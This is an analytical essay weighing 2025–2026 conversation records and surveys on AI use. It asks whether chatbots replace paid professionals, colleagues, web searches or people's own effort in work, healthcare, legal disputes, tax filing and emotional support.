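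OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that users are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or an analysis, at work as outside it. Outside work, they most often ask for information or advice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. They may have moved more of their existing tasks to ChatGPT or found new things to do with it, but message counts don't show which.

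Claude's users are more focused on work. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic reported that around 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. It counts coursework separately, so the total share outside paid work is higher. Earlier editions each used a single week of data, but Anthropic now samples conversations every day, so it can track use by the hour.

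At weekends, users move from business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Conversations about starting a business also peak then. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average, and requests for advice about sleep peak at around five in the morning. Without AI, most of the users asking about sleep at that hour would probably have searched the web or lain awake, though a few might have made a doctor's appointment later.

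Tax questions show the clearest link to a date. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, they were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Most people who ask just before the deadline have to file a return with or without a chatbot, so little of the filing itself is new activity. Many of them are probably doing their own returns, like most of the taxpayers in Bramwell's survey, so the chatbot would replace reading the instructions or asking a relative. Some may still be asking questions they would not otherwise have looked into.

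Anthropic also sorts conversations by what Claude produces. Explanations are the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. A quarter of personal conversations produce an explanation, 22% a recommendation and only 6% a document, while in work conversations documents are the most common output, at 20%. More than 80% of creative writing is personal, and most of that is fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Hardly anyone would have paid a writer for these, so people would otherwise have written them unaided or not at all. Translation is harder to classify because it is 42% work and 44% personal, and paid translators could have done either kind.

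### How far the records can go

From these records, people's own effort seems to be a very common alternative to AI. Outside work, people mostly ask for information and advice, which they could already look up. They also ask more about the things they spend more of their own time on. Across the broadest categories in Google's data, an activity's share of people's time accounts for nearly half of the variation in its share of conversations. Among narrower activities, research for homework, comparison shopping, and repairing vehicles and appliances take up a much larger share of conversations than of people's time.

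The official names of those last two activities end in "by self". A conversation about a noise in the car is classified under repairs that the owner does, and the owner may well go on to do them. But without AI, the owner might have taken the car to a garage. In that case a mechanic has lost paid work, and the statistics record a household chore. Exposure scores have the opposite bias, because they tie every task to a paid worker. Coyle, who reviewed Google's study and wrote a comment for it, thinks household use of AI might reduce demand for paid services such as therapy and tax preparation. The study's figures don't show how often this happens.

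The records also leave out much business use. Google's classified data contain no paid API traffic and nothing from Workspace, its office software. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes the coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. If people had 1,000 conversations on personal accounts, 865 of them outside work, and another 500 on accounts that their employers pay for, all of them for work, counting both would lower the share outside work from 86.5% to 58%.

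The missing part is also where one would expect AI to replace the most expert labour. A company that had replaced its translators with a program would probably send its texts through a paid API, so Google's sample would not include them. The low figure for automation therefore comes from data that omit the place where automation is most likely. The data on personal use have gaps too, because OpenAI (2026) excludes users who give their age as under 18, which leaves out a good deal of homework.

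All three companies sell the products whose use they measure. Iscenko and colleagues report no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, which is a convenient result for Google. They also put a dollar value on the time AI saves at home, although they had to assume how much time that is. Axios pointed out that personal use could help OpenAI sell advertising. None of this shows that the figures are wrong. OpenAI publishes its classifier's instructions and lets anyone download its tables, and Google reports its error rates in detail, even though they are unflattering. But for good privacy reasons, outsiders can't reread the conversations and sort them differently.

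Conversation records rarely show what users would have done without AI, but Anthropic has linked its own records to a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users. In the survey, 86% said AI made their work faster, while 27% reported savings on services they would otherwise have had to buy. About 30% of those who gave an occupation worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, so the figures are weak evidence about people in general. The 27% also doesn't measure how often people saved money, since someone who avoided one lawyer's bill in a year counts as much as someone who avoids one every week.

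## Surveys that ask workers who used to do the task

People who use AI at work often know who did the task before. For example, an office manager who used to send sales figures to an analyst and now pastes them into a chatbot can report that change in a survey.

The manager's employer pays for every hour she works, whereas the illustrator in the tax example read the website without pay. If AI shortens a task the manager already did herself, it therefore replaces some paid labour, but nobody else loses a task. Asking people about work they used to do themselves thus measures something different from asking about work they used to hand over.

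### Work that used to go to a colleague or contractor

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, chose ten common office tasks from O\*NET, such as analysing data and maintaining records. For each task, it asked whether people used AI, how much of the task AI did, and whether AI had taken over work that used to go to someone else. Ipsos (2026), the polling company that ran the survey, used a panel that it recruits by sampling home addresses, so the respondents resemble American workers in general more closely than people who sign up for surveys online do.

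One in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The most common task was analysing data, which 7.1% of respondents named, followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). None of the other seven tasks can have been above 5.3%, so the average share of respondents naming each of the ten tasks is at most 5.5%.

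These percentages show how many people noticed a change, but they are a poor guide to how much work moved. If a team of ten stops sending its charts to a freelancer, all ten can truthfully answer yes, although the freelancer has lost perhaps two hours of work a week. A sole trader who drops the agency that did all her bookkeeping adds only one yes, although the agency loses far more work.

Some respondents probably also answered yes when AI had taken over only part of a task. Among workers who design computer systems or software, 10% said AI does all or nearly all of that task, and the share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Yet 7.1% of all respondents, including those who never analyse data, said AI had taken over data analysis that their team once delegated. People who always delegated their analysis may not count themselves as doing it, which would explain some of the difference.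 Yes answers for partial handovers would explain the rest, and would mean the 20% overstates complete handovers.

Asking workers who used to do a task also may not reveal who would do it now without AI. A firm might have cut its budget for contractors in 2024, leaving an employee to do their work with a chatbot. She would correctly report that a contractor used to do it, but without the chatbot she would have to do it herself or leave it undone.

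In most cases AI helps with part of a task that the worker still does. Among workers who do a given task, the share who use AI for it at all ranges from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing systems and software, with reading documents at 39% and analysing data at 46%. Respondents said that 37% of tasks took less time than before when AI helped with part of the work, compared with 53% when it did most or all of the work. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer.

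People report no time saved on nearly half of the tasks that AI mostly does for them. Epoch AI suggests that they may be doing more of the task, or doing it better. Another possible explanation is that they used to delegate the task. A manager who used to spend two minutes emailing figures to an analyst may now spend fifteen getting a usable chart out of a chatbot. The manager, who answers the survey, would report no time saved, even though the analyst saves an afternoon.

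Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including only 6% with no changes at all. They heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. So people usually check what they get, though light editing can also mean the stakes were low or the user couldn't spot the mistakes. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

### Tasks people used to do themselves, and tasks they have added

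In March 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 719 employed people who had used AI in the past week whether it now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and whether they had started new tasks at work that they wouldn't have done without it (Ipsos, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) gives higher figures than Ipsos (2026) for the same survey because it leaves out people who used AI mainly for personal purposes.

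| | All employed people who used AI in the past week (719) | Those who used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks (373) |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does part of the job they used to do themselves | 20% | 27% |
| They have started new tasks because of AI | 15% | 21% |

In the smaller group, nearly half of those with new tasks said that AI hadn't taken over any of their old ones. So about 11% of the group reported both changes, and roughly 37% reported at least one. The other 63% use AI for work but reported neither change, so it presumably helps them with work they would otherwise have done unaided.

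The headline figure was 20% in both the March and July surveys, but the July figure is a share of all workers, while the March figure is a share of workers who had recently used AI. If about the same proportion of adults had jobs in both samples, the March figure comes to around 11% of all workers. Taken literally, almost twice as many workers would have AI taking over colleagues' or contractors' tasks as have it taking over their own.

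That is hard to believe, and the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. In March people had to recall, without prompts, any part of their job that AI now does. In July they went through a list of ten tasks, each of which could prompt a memory, and they could include work their whole team had delegated. AI use also grew between March and July. To compare the two kinds of replacement properly, a survey would have to ask the same people about the same tasks and offer both answers.

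A broader question produced a much lower figure. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Only 4.5% reported using it instead of hiring a person, compared with 35.1% who reported searching for information. "Hiring" suggests paying a plumber or an accountant, so an employee who no longer asks the design department for help probably would not have counted that. The survey is also old for research on AI use.

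Even the March 2026 figures may already be too low. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Epoch AI started a monthly tracker in October with 2,015 adults, but it changed some of the questions. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), "past 7 days" has replaced "past week", and the highest answer for days of use is now "5 or more days". The tracker therefore can't extend Edelman's series, because it doesn't separate six days of use from five, and part of any change since March could come from the new wording.

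### Two thousand tasks, ten at a time

Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher cover about 2,000 tasks, which represent a wider range of jobs than ten tasks can. They describe their method in full in a working paper published by Equitable Growth. Respondents type in their job title and choose the closest matching occupation. They then see the ten activities rated most important for that occupation in O\*NET and tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use AI at work then tick the activities it regularly helps them with.

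The adoption rate for a task is the percentage of people who use AI for it among those who do the task. For preparing research reports, the rate is 60.7%. The results combine responses from nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds of an online survey between August 2025 and May 2026.

Bick and colleagues call AI use widespread because in over 80% of occupations, and for over 40% of tasks, more than one worker in five uses it. They call it shallow because most people who do a typical task still do it without AI. The highest rate for any task is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and the rate is zero for driving trucks and for collecting specimens from patients. Among computer and information research scientists, 87.3% use AI, but they use it for different parts of the job, so there is no single task for which nearly all of them use it.

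Two people with the same job and task often differ in whether they use AI, and their age, sex and education explain little of the difference. In their summary for Equitable Growth, Bick and colleagues point to experience, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This variation hints at what AI users would have done without it. If most people who prepare a certain kind of report still write it unaided, a colleague who uses AI would probably have written it unaided too.

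However, the method makes that answer more likely because respondents can choose only from the main tasks of their own occupation. A nurse who uses AI to write a small program for the ward's rota cannot report that task. Chin and Richmond's study of ChatGPT messages suggests that people use AI for tasks outside their occupation fairly often. Those tasks are also the most likely to have been done by a specialist before, or not done at all. Respondents may also overlook AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

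The survey's figures differ a lot from those based on conversation records. In a comparison of the survey with published data on Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 (a perfect match would be 1). The main reason seems to be that classifiers work from the conversation, which usually doesn't reveal the user's job. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph of a contract, the classifier labels the task as editing text, while in the survey the lawyer would tick drafting legal documents.

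The ten most common tasks account for between 46% and 61% of use in the conversation records, but 22% in the survey. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Most of these users are probably polishing their own reports and emails, which no editor would have seen. Researchers who use the records to work out which occupations AI affects could therefore wrongly conclude that it is mainly replacing editors.

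The two methods also weight people differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix code forty times a day adds forty conversations a day to the records but counts only once in the survey. Conversation records are therefore better for measuring how much people use AI, while a survey is better for measuring how many people use it for a given task, because the survey includes people who don't use AI.

### Work that nobody would have done

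The largest collection of workers' comments on this comes from the interviews with 80,508 Claude users in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). Of those who mentioned effects on their productivity, 48% described an increase in scope, meaning they could do new kinds of things, and 40% described an increase in speed. One delivery driver was using Claude to start an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music app.

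Workers who report wider scope may be doing work that no one would have done otherwise, or work that an expert would have been paid to do. One respondent with no technical background described becoming a full-stack developer, someone who builds both the visible and the hidden parts of software. If he would otherwise have hired a developer, AI replaced paid work, but if he couldn't have afforded one, the software is new. Another respondent mentioned that a social media manager would have been over budget, so AI didn't replace a paid expert in that case, but few people volunteer that kind of detail.

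The interview results also depend on how Claude read and sorted the answers, because Anthropic didn't ask people directly whether AI had widened the scope of their work or sped it up. The 48% excludes the 42% of respondents who gave no clear indication of any effect on productivity, so it describes well under half of everyone interviewed. All the respondents had personal accounts and had agreed to talk about Claude, so they probably like it more than most people do. People may also be more inclined to mention a new ability than a familiar chore that now takes less time.

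In a much smaller study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Asked directly what would have happened without Claude, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not have been done. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. They also used Claude to fix "papercuts", small annoyances that people normally put off. These fixes made up 8.6% of the tasks in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

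The question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is unusually well worded because it asks about work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't, which excludes tasks that a colleague would have picked up. But respondents could only choose from five bands, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, so calculating an average requires assigning a number to each band. If Anthropic used the midpoints, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and even a workplace where nobody did any new work would average 10%. The form also began by asking for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged employees from playing down the company's product.

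The staff estimated that they used Claude for 59% of their work, so by their estimates about a sixth of all their work would not have been done without it. This would greatly change calculations of time saved. Suppose 100 tasks each take four hours unaided and one hour with AI. The apparent saving is 300 hours. If 27 of the tasks would not have been done without AI, the other 73 save 219 hours and the 27 new ones add 27 hours of work, so the real saving is 192 hours, or 64% of the apparent one.

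Consistent with this, the staff reported spending somewhat less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more. Each engineer completed 67% more code changes per day when the engineering teams adopted Claude Code, although that count includes old work done faster as well as new work. Anthropic mentions research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped them up. People who misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI may also misjudge whether they would have done it at all.

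AI company staff are not typical workers. They have more ideas for software than they can build, early access to the best tools, and managers who want them to experiment. A payroll clerk who has a fixed number of payslips to issue each month has less room for new activity, however good the tools are. On the other hand, the staff were using mid-2025 models, and better ones would make more of their postponed tasks worth doing.

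### Hours saved and jobs lost

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that few workers save a lot of time with AI. The Northeastern University survey included 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. It found that 55% don't use AI regularly for work, while a third use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. Just 9% say it saves them eight hours or more, and they account for over half of all the hours saved.

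The people who report saving time are mostly well educated and well paid. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% report saving at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. The share ranges from 74% in information and technology to 20% in hospitality and service. If AI mainly shortens people's own tasks, most of the labour it replaces at work is that of well-paid people who still have their jobs.

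The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may be unusually comfortable with computers. But the share who use AI is close to what other surveys found. Among the workers, 45% use AI at least monthly, the same share that Bick and colleagues found using it for work in May 2026. In Epoch AI's July survey, which sampled more carefully, 469 of the 1,103 valid respondents (43%) had used AI for work in the past week, according to a later Epoch AI analysis.

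The number of hours saved is less certain, because it depends on what people compare with. Suppose a worker used to make two charts a week by hand, at an hour each, and now makes ten with AI, at fifteen minutes each. She saves seven and a half hours compared with making all ten by hand, but spends half an hour more than she used to, and she could report either in good faith. A few people account for most of the reported hours, so if those who report eight hours or more are really saving half as much as they think, the total for all workers falls by more than a quarter.

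Some of the saved time evidently goes into extra work. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer now expects more of them than before it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Lazer and colleagues didn't establish how much of the extra work is new and how much used to be someone else's job.

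The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked workers about whole jobs. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), he describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that the polling company YouGov ran in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Roughly 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had won a promotion they connected with AI. On each question, 3% to 4% weren't sure, about as many as reported losing a job.

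Everyone in Dixon's sample had a job, so the 3% includes only people who lost a job to AI and found another. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time, so even if half of the unemployed had lost their last job to AI, including them would raise the share only to about 5% of the labour force. People who gave up looking for work would add to that.

Neither job figure can be very exact, because each depends on workers knowing why a job was created or lost. Dixon's question about new jobs gave AI data labelling as an example, but people who classified images for a living in 2022 may now have a different title for much the same work. Losses are even harder to attribute. A tax preparer whose office closes after its clients start asking chatbots at home may believe the rent was the cause and tell a pollster that AI had nothing to do with it.

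## Surveys on medical, legal and financial advice

People who stop seeing a professional often know why, though the professional may never find out. Pollsters have asked patients about this most directly. For West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits that works on healthcare costs, surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them, at least once in that time, not to see a healthcare provider they would otherwise have seen.

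### Fourteen people in a hundred

Out of every 100 recent users, 14 skipped at least one visit because of AI. West Health says that 84 still saw a provider, but West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists only "yes" and "no" as answers, so the 84 are probably everyone who said no. The other two presumably gave no answer. Someone who asked about a mild rash and never meant to show it to a doctor would also have had to say no. The survey is good evidence that about 14 people in 100 skipped a visit, but it doesn't show how many of the others went to one.

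In a poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF (2026), a nonprofit that researches health policy, 58% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or another provider, so about 42% didn't. The two surveys cover different periods, so we can't subtract the other survey's 14% from this 42%. But the gap suggests that many people who ask AI and then don't see a provider wouldn't have seen one anyway.

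The 14% is also a share of people, not visits, and it doesn't account for visits that AI prompted. In the same survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify health issues earlier, which may have led some of them to see a doctor, while 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.

West Health projects the 14% to roughly 14 million American adults. The projection must start from a larger group than the 66 million adults, a quarter of the total, who use AI for health according to its press release, because 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. According to West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 24% of all adults and 59% of recent users had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. For both figures to be right, recent users must make up about 40% of adults, or some 105 million people. 14% of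 that group is a little under 15 million, which is consistent with the projection after allowing for rounding.

The 25% and 40% figures probably differ because of how the question was asked. Someone who asked a chatbot how much protein lentils contain may not remember it as health advice until they see nutrition in a list of topics. Based on the 40% figure, about one American adult in twenty skipped a visit in a month because of AI, though it would be closer to one in thirty based on the 25% figure.

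### Around the visit, or without one

In West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 59% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they prefer to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they prefer to do it after seeing one. Each reason was a separate yes-or-no question, and at least 15% of users must have said yes to both.

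Research after a visit adds to what the doctor did, although it may replace a phone call to the practice. Research beforehand is harder to interpret. Only 9% of all adults, or a little under a quarter of recent users, had asked AI to help them prepare for a doctor's visit. Many of the 59% who did research beforehand were perhaps trying to decide whether they needed a doctor at all, and some will have decided that they didn't. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who uses chatbots both before and after appointments. She had AI explain her lab results after seeing a specialist, and she regularly asks it whether an ailment is worth taking time off work for an appointment.

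Other people had no doctor's visit to research. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of recent users turned to AI because they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't access a provider. These groups also overlap, so together they make up between 16% and 30% of recent users. West Health discusses them as people who use AI in place of a provider, but they had no visit to give up, so AI replaced either nothing or whatever they would have found through a web search.

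The skipped visits more likely came from the 27% who said they didn't want to pay and the 21% who said they didn't have time to make an appointment. Most of these people could presumably have seen a doctor if the problem had seemed serious enough.

### Three polls on cost

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, published in August 2026, gives cost a much larger role than the other two surveys do, mostly because the surveys are worded differently.

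| | West Health | KFF | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the survey | October to December 2025 | February to March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Period asked about | Past 30 days | Past year | None ("ever use") |
| Adults who use AI for health | 25%, or about 40% if asked topic by topic | 32% | 34% |
| Users who gave cost as a reason | 14% unable to pay for a visit, 27% didn't want to pay | 19% couldn't afford a provider (a "major reason") | About 65% wanted information at little or no cost |

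Almost anyone who uses a free chatbot can agree that the information cost them little, but they would have said the same of a search engine, so this answer doesn't imply that they would otherwise have paid a doctor. Being unable to afford a provider does imply that they wouldn't have seen one. The other reasons in Pew's survey are more informative. In the topline results, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 42% of chatbot users have used one to learn more about a diagnosis from a provider and 39% to understand lab results. Those people had already had professional care. The survey also found that 29% have used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a provider, which could prevent a visit or prompt one.

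Better-off Americans are more likely to use AI for health, but poorer users are more likely to turn to it because they can't afford a doctor. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. But in a later poll, KFF (2026) found that about three in ten people at every income level used AI for health at least monthly. Among the AI health users in KFF's earlier poll, 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000 said the cost of a provider was a major reason they used it. In West Health's survey, 32% of recent users earning less than $24,000 said they had been unable to pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

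This is roughly what Becker's concept of full price would predict. AI probably replaces doctors mainly for people who could have afforded one, while the people who use it when they would otherwise have gone without advice are probably mainly poor. Breaking down skipped visits by income would test that.

Age makes as much difference as income. Among AI health users under 30, 38% told KFF that a major reason they used AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Young users are also less likely to follow up with a doctor. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, which is nearly three in five of the young users. Some of this must be because young people are healthier and ask about less serious problems.

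### The web search in the background

None of these surveys asked people whether they would otherwise have searched the web, which is the obvious alternative for many health questions. There is strong indirect evidence that many would have. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine in the past year, about twice the share who had used AI. Raynes and Maese found that 55% of recent users had got their AI health information from tools built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. They may have searched as usual and read the summary at the top without clicking on the links. Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, told Swenson and Sanders that he sees AI as "a better entry portal into web search".

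In American healthcare, AI seems mostly to replace web searches, very often for people who also see a doctor. In a given month it replaces a doctor's visit for about one user in seven, and roughly one to two in seven use it when they couldn't see a doctor. One user in seven is still a lot of people, and we can't tell from the surveys how many of them needed the visit.

### When the doctor is free

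Some people in Britain use AI in place of doctors, even though most can see a general practitioner (GP) without paying. The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults in March 2026 for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). A quarter of them had used a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a GP or another part of the National Health Service (NHS), and 15% had used one instead. Respondents could choose both answers.

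Using AI "instead" of the NHS can mean several things. Among the 866 respondents who had used AI for health or wellbeing, 21% had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response. That is about 9% of everyone surveyed, while 15% said they had used AI instead of the NHS, so at least two-fifths of that group didn't report deciding against care because of a chatbot. Some had probably given up on an appointment before they opened the chatbot, since a quarter of users gave long waits for NHS services as one of their top three reasons. Others may never have planned to make one, as 39% said they weren't sure their concern was serious enough for a GP.

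Of the same users, 76% said a chatbot had at some time encouraged them to seek professional care. Chatbots give this advice so routinely that it can't have led to an extra appointment every time. But if it did even occasionally, the net loss of visits is smaller than the 21% suggests, and the survey doesn't rule out a net gain.

### Doctors, advisers and lawyers compared

*Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults that covered three professions. Only the 51% who already used AI tools to search the internet answered the questions about replacing professionals, so the published percentages overstate how common this is among the public.

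| Use AI "often or always" as a substitute for | AI search users | AI search users aged 18 to 34 | All adults, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthcare professional | 19% | 30% | 10% |
| A finance professional | 17% | 28% | 9% |
| A legal professional | 13% | 22% | 7% |

The last column assumes that people who don't use AI search never replace a professional with AI.

The legal figure is hard to take literally, because most people don't need a lawyer often. Respondents may be asking AI about a refund or a parking fine, then agreeing when a pollster suggests that a lawyer could have answered. The question presents the expert as the alternative, as did the poll that offered people a choice between AI and a tax professional. The survey also asked how much people rely on AI compared with ordinary search when they make decisions. They relied on AI more only for drafting text and managing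 money, and relied on search engines at least as much for everything else, including health.

### People with a legal dispute

Official publications sometimes assume that AI replaces lawyers. Keating and Gosling (2026), in *AI in Legal Services*, a research report for the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, write that people increasingly use AI tools "instead of talking to a lawyer". Their survey doesn't test this, because they asked 1,000 people what they expect of AI in the coming years; 64%, for example, expect it to make legal services more affordable. The experts they interviewed described something closer to a division of labour, in which clients bring lawyers documents they have already drafted with AI.

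Better evidence comes from *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, for which JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the last two years, and 233 of those (16%, or about 7% of the whole sample) had used a chatbot for help with it. This is another reason to doubt the figure from Which?, because it seems unlikely that as many people regularly use AI in place of a lawyer as have used it for a dispute at all. Some of the people Which? counted may, however, have used AI for wills, contracts and other legal business that involves no dispute.

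Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users turned to an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as search engines, government websites, family and friends, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. Even if the chatbot counts as one of the 3.7, they still used an average of 2.7 others. They were also somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, or a legal helpline.

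Solicitors are the exception. Among people with a dispute, 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of those who had not used one. If chatbots caused the whole gap, about 11% of chatbot users went without a solicitor they would otherwise have consulted. Since 16% of people with a dispute used a chatbot, solicitors would have lost fewer than two potential clients for every 100 such people.

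That estimate could be too high or too low. With only 233 chatbot users, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 17 percentage points. Chatbot users were younger, and they may have had smaller disputes or less money for a solicitor, in which case they would have gone without one anyway. But they also consulted twice as many sources as everyone else, so they might be expected to see solicitors more often, too. The gap would then understate the business solicitors lost.

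The conversations that 77 of the users shared are mostly about problems such as faulty goods, deposits, evictions and dismissals, for which legal aid is seldom available. Some users already had a lawyer, and AI supplemented the lawyer's work. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language", and another was unimpressed to learn that a solicitor had checked the height of a building on Google Maps.

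An older survey of 4,017 people helps to show what users might have done before chatbots. According to Legal Futures' *High level of consumer satisfaction with legal services providers, says research*, 44% of people with a legal need took professional advice, 27% dealt with it without help, 14% did nothing and 12% asked friends or family. More than half therefore had no professional for a chatbot to replace. The legal surveys suggest that people mostly use AI alongside the other things they try themselves, and that some use it when they would otherwise have had no help. Solicitors may also lose a small number of clients to AI, although the evidence for that is a single comparison.

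### Tax returns and money

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) covers 1,200 people who had filed by late March. Of these, 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, 11% for the first time. Among filers under 45, 30% had used it, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. The most common uses were answering questions about rules and deductions (20% of all filers), deciding which deductions to claim (18%) and checking the return for errors (18%). The 20% figure is higher than the 19% who had used AI because the question also covered people who planned to use it.

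The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, concludes that filers use AI as a second opinion rather than as their main way of filing. The list of uses supports that, but doesn't show where the first opinion came from. AI checked an expert's work if a preparer did the return, but if the filer used software, it replaced a search through the help pages or perhaps a call to an accountant. The older figures from the Tax Policy Center suggest that price alone wouldn't draw many people away from paid services. Among filers under 65 who paid to file, more chose their method mainly for ease of use or accuracy than for cost. A chatbot that explains a rule clearly may make filing easier, but it may not reassure someone who pays to avoid an audit.

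Some of the tax questions were new. Among people with income from tips or overtime, which recent tax changes had made partly deductible, 39% used AI, compared with 9% of other filers. They are much younger on average, but their rate also exceeds the 30% among all filers under 45. Few of them would have asked about these deductions a year earlier, because the rules were different, so AI use for taxes can rise without a fall in anything else. Still, without a chatbot they might have looked up the same rule on a website or asked a preparer.

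Meanwhile, free help from a person became harder to find. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the US tax authority, reports that the number of fully staffed Taxpayer Assistance Centers fell from 102 in the 2025 filing season to 42 in 2026. A filer who used to visit a center that is no longer fully staffed, and who now asks a chatbot, would realistically have had to travel farther, use a website or guess without AI.

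In tax filing, AI seems mostly to support people's own work and replace reading and searching. These surveys don't show that it has taken many clients from tax preparers. There is less evidence on savings, debts and investments. People in the Which? survey relied on AI more than on ordinary search for managing money, so it probably most often replaces web searches there too. The 17% who said they often or always use it in place of a finance professional may include some who have left an adviser, but also many who never had one.

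## Surveys on friends, family and colleagues

Friends and relatives listen for free, so nobody loses a fee or a job when someone takes a problem to a chatbot instead. Surveys are the main way to find out how often this happens, but most measure only whether people use AI for emotional support, not what they would have done without it.

A survey can show whether a chatbot replaced help from a friend only if it asks about the friend as well as the chatbot. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot late at night whether she was in the wrong. Without the chatbot, she might have phoned a friend, in which case it replaced that call. She might instead have lain awake and told nobody, in which case it replaced no one's help. Or she might ask the chatbot tonight and still talk to the friend tomorrow.

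### How many people take personal problems to AI

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers American teenagers (1,458 of them, according to Courthouse News). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) includes people up to age 21. Pew's February 2026 survey covers adults, as does a British survey in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI systems.

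| Survey | Sample | Use of AI it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever, "to get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
| RAND, November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | For advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed" | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 American adults | Ever, "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
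| AI Security Institute | 2,028 people in the UK | In the past year, for companionship, emotional support or social interaction | 33% |

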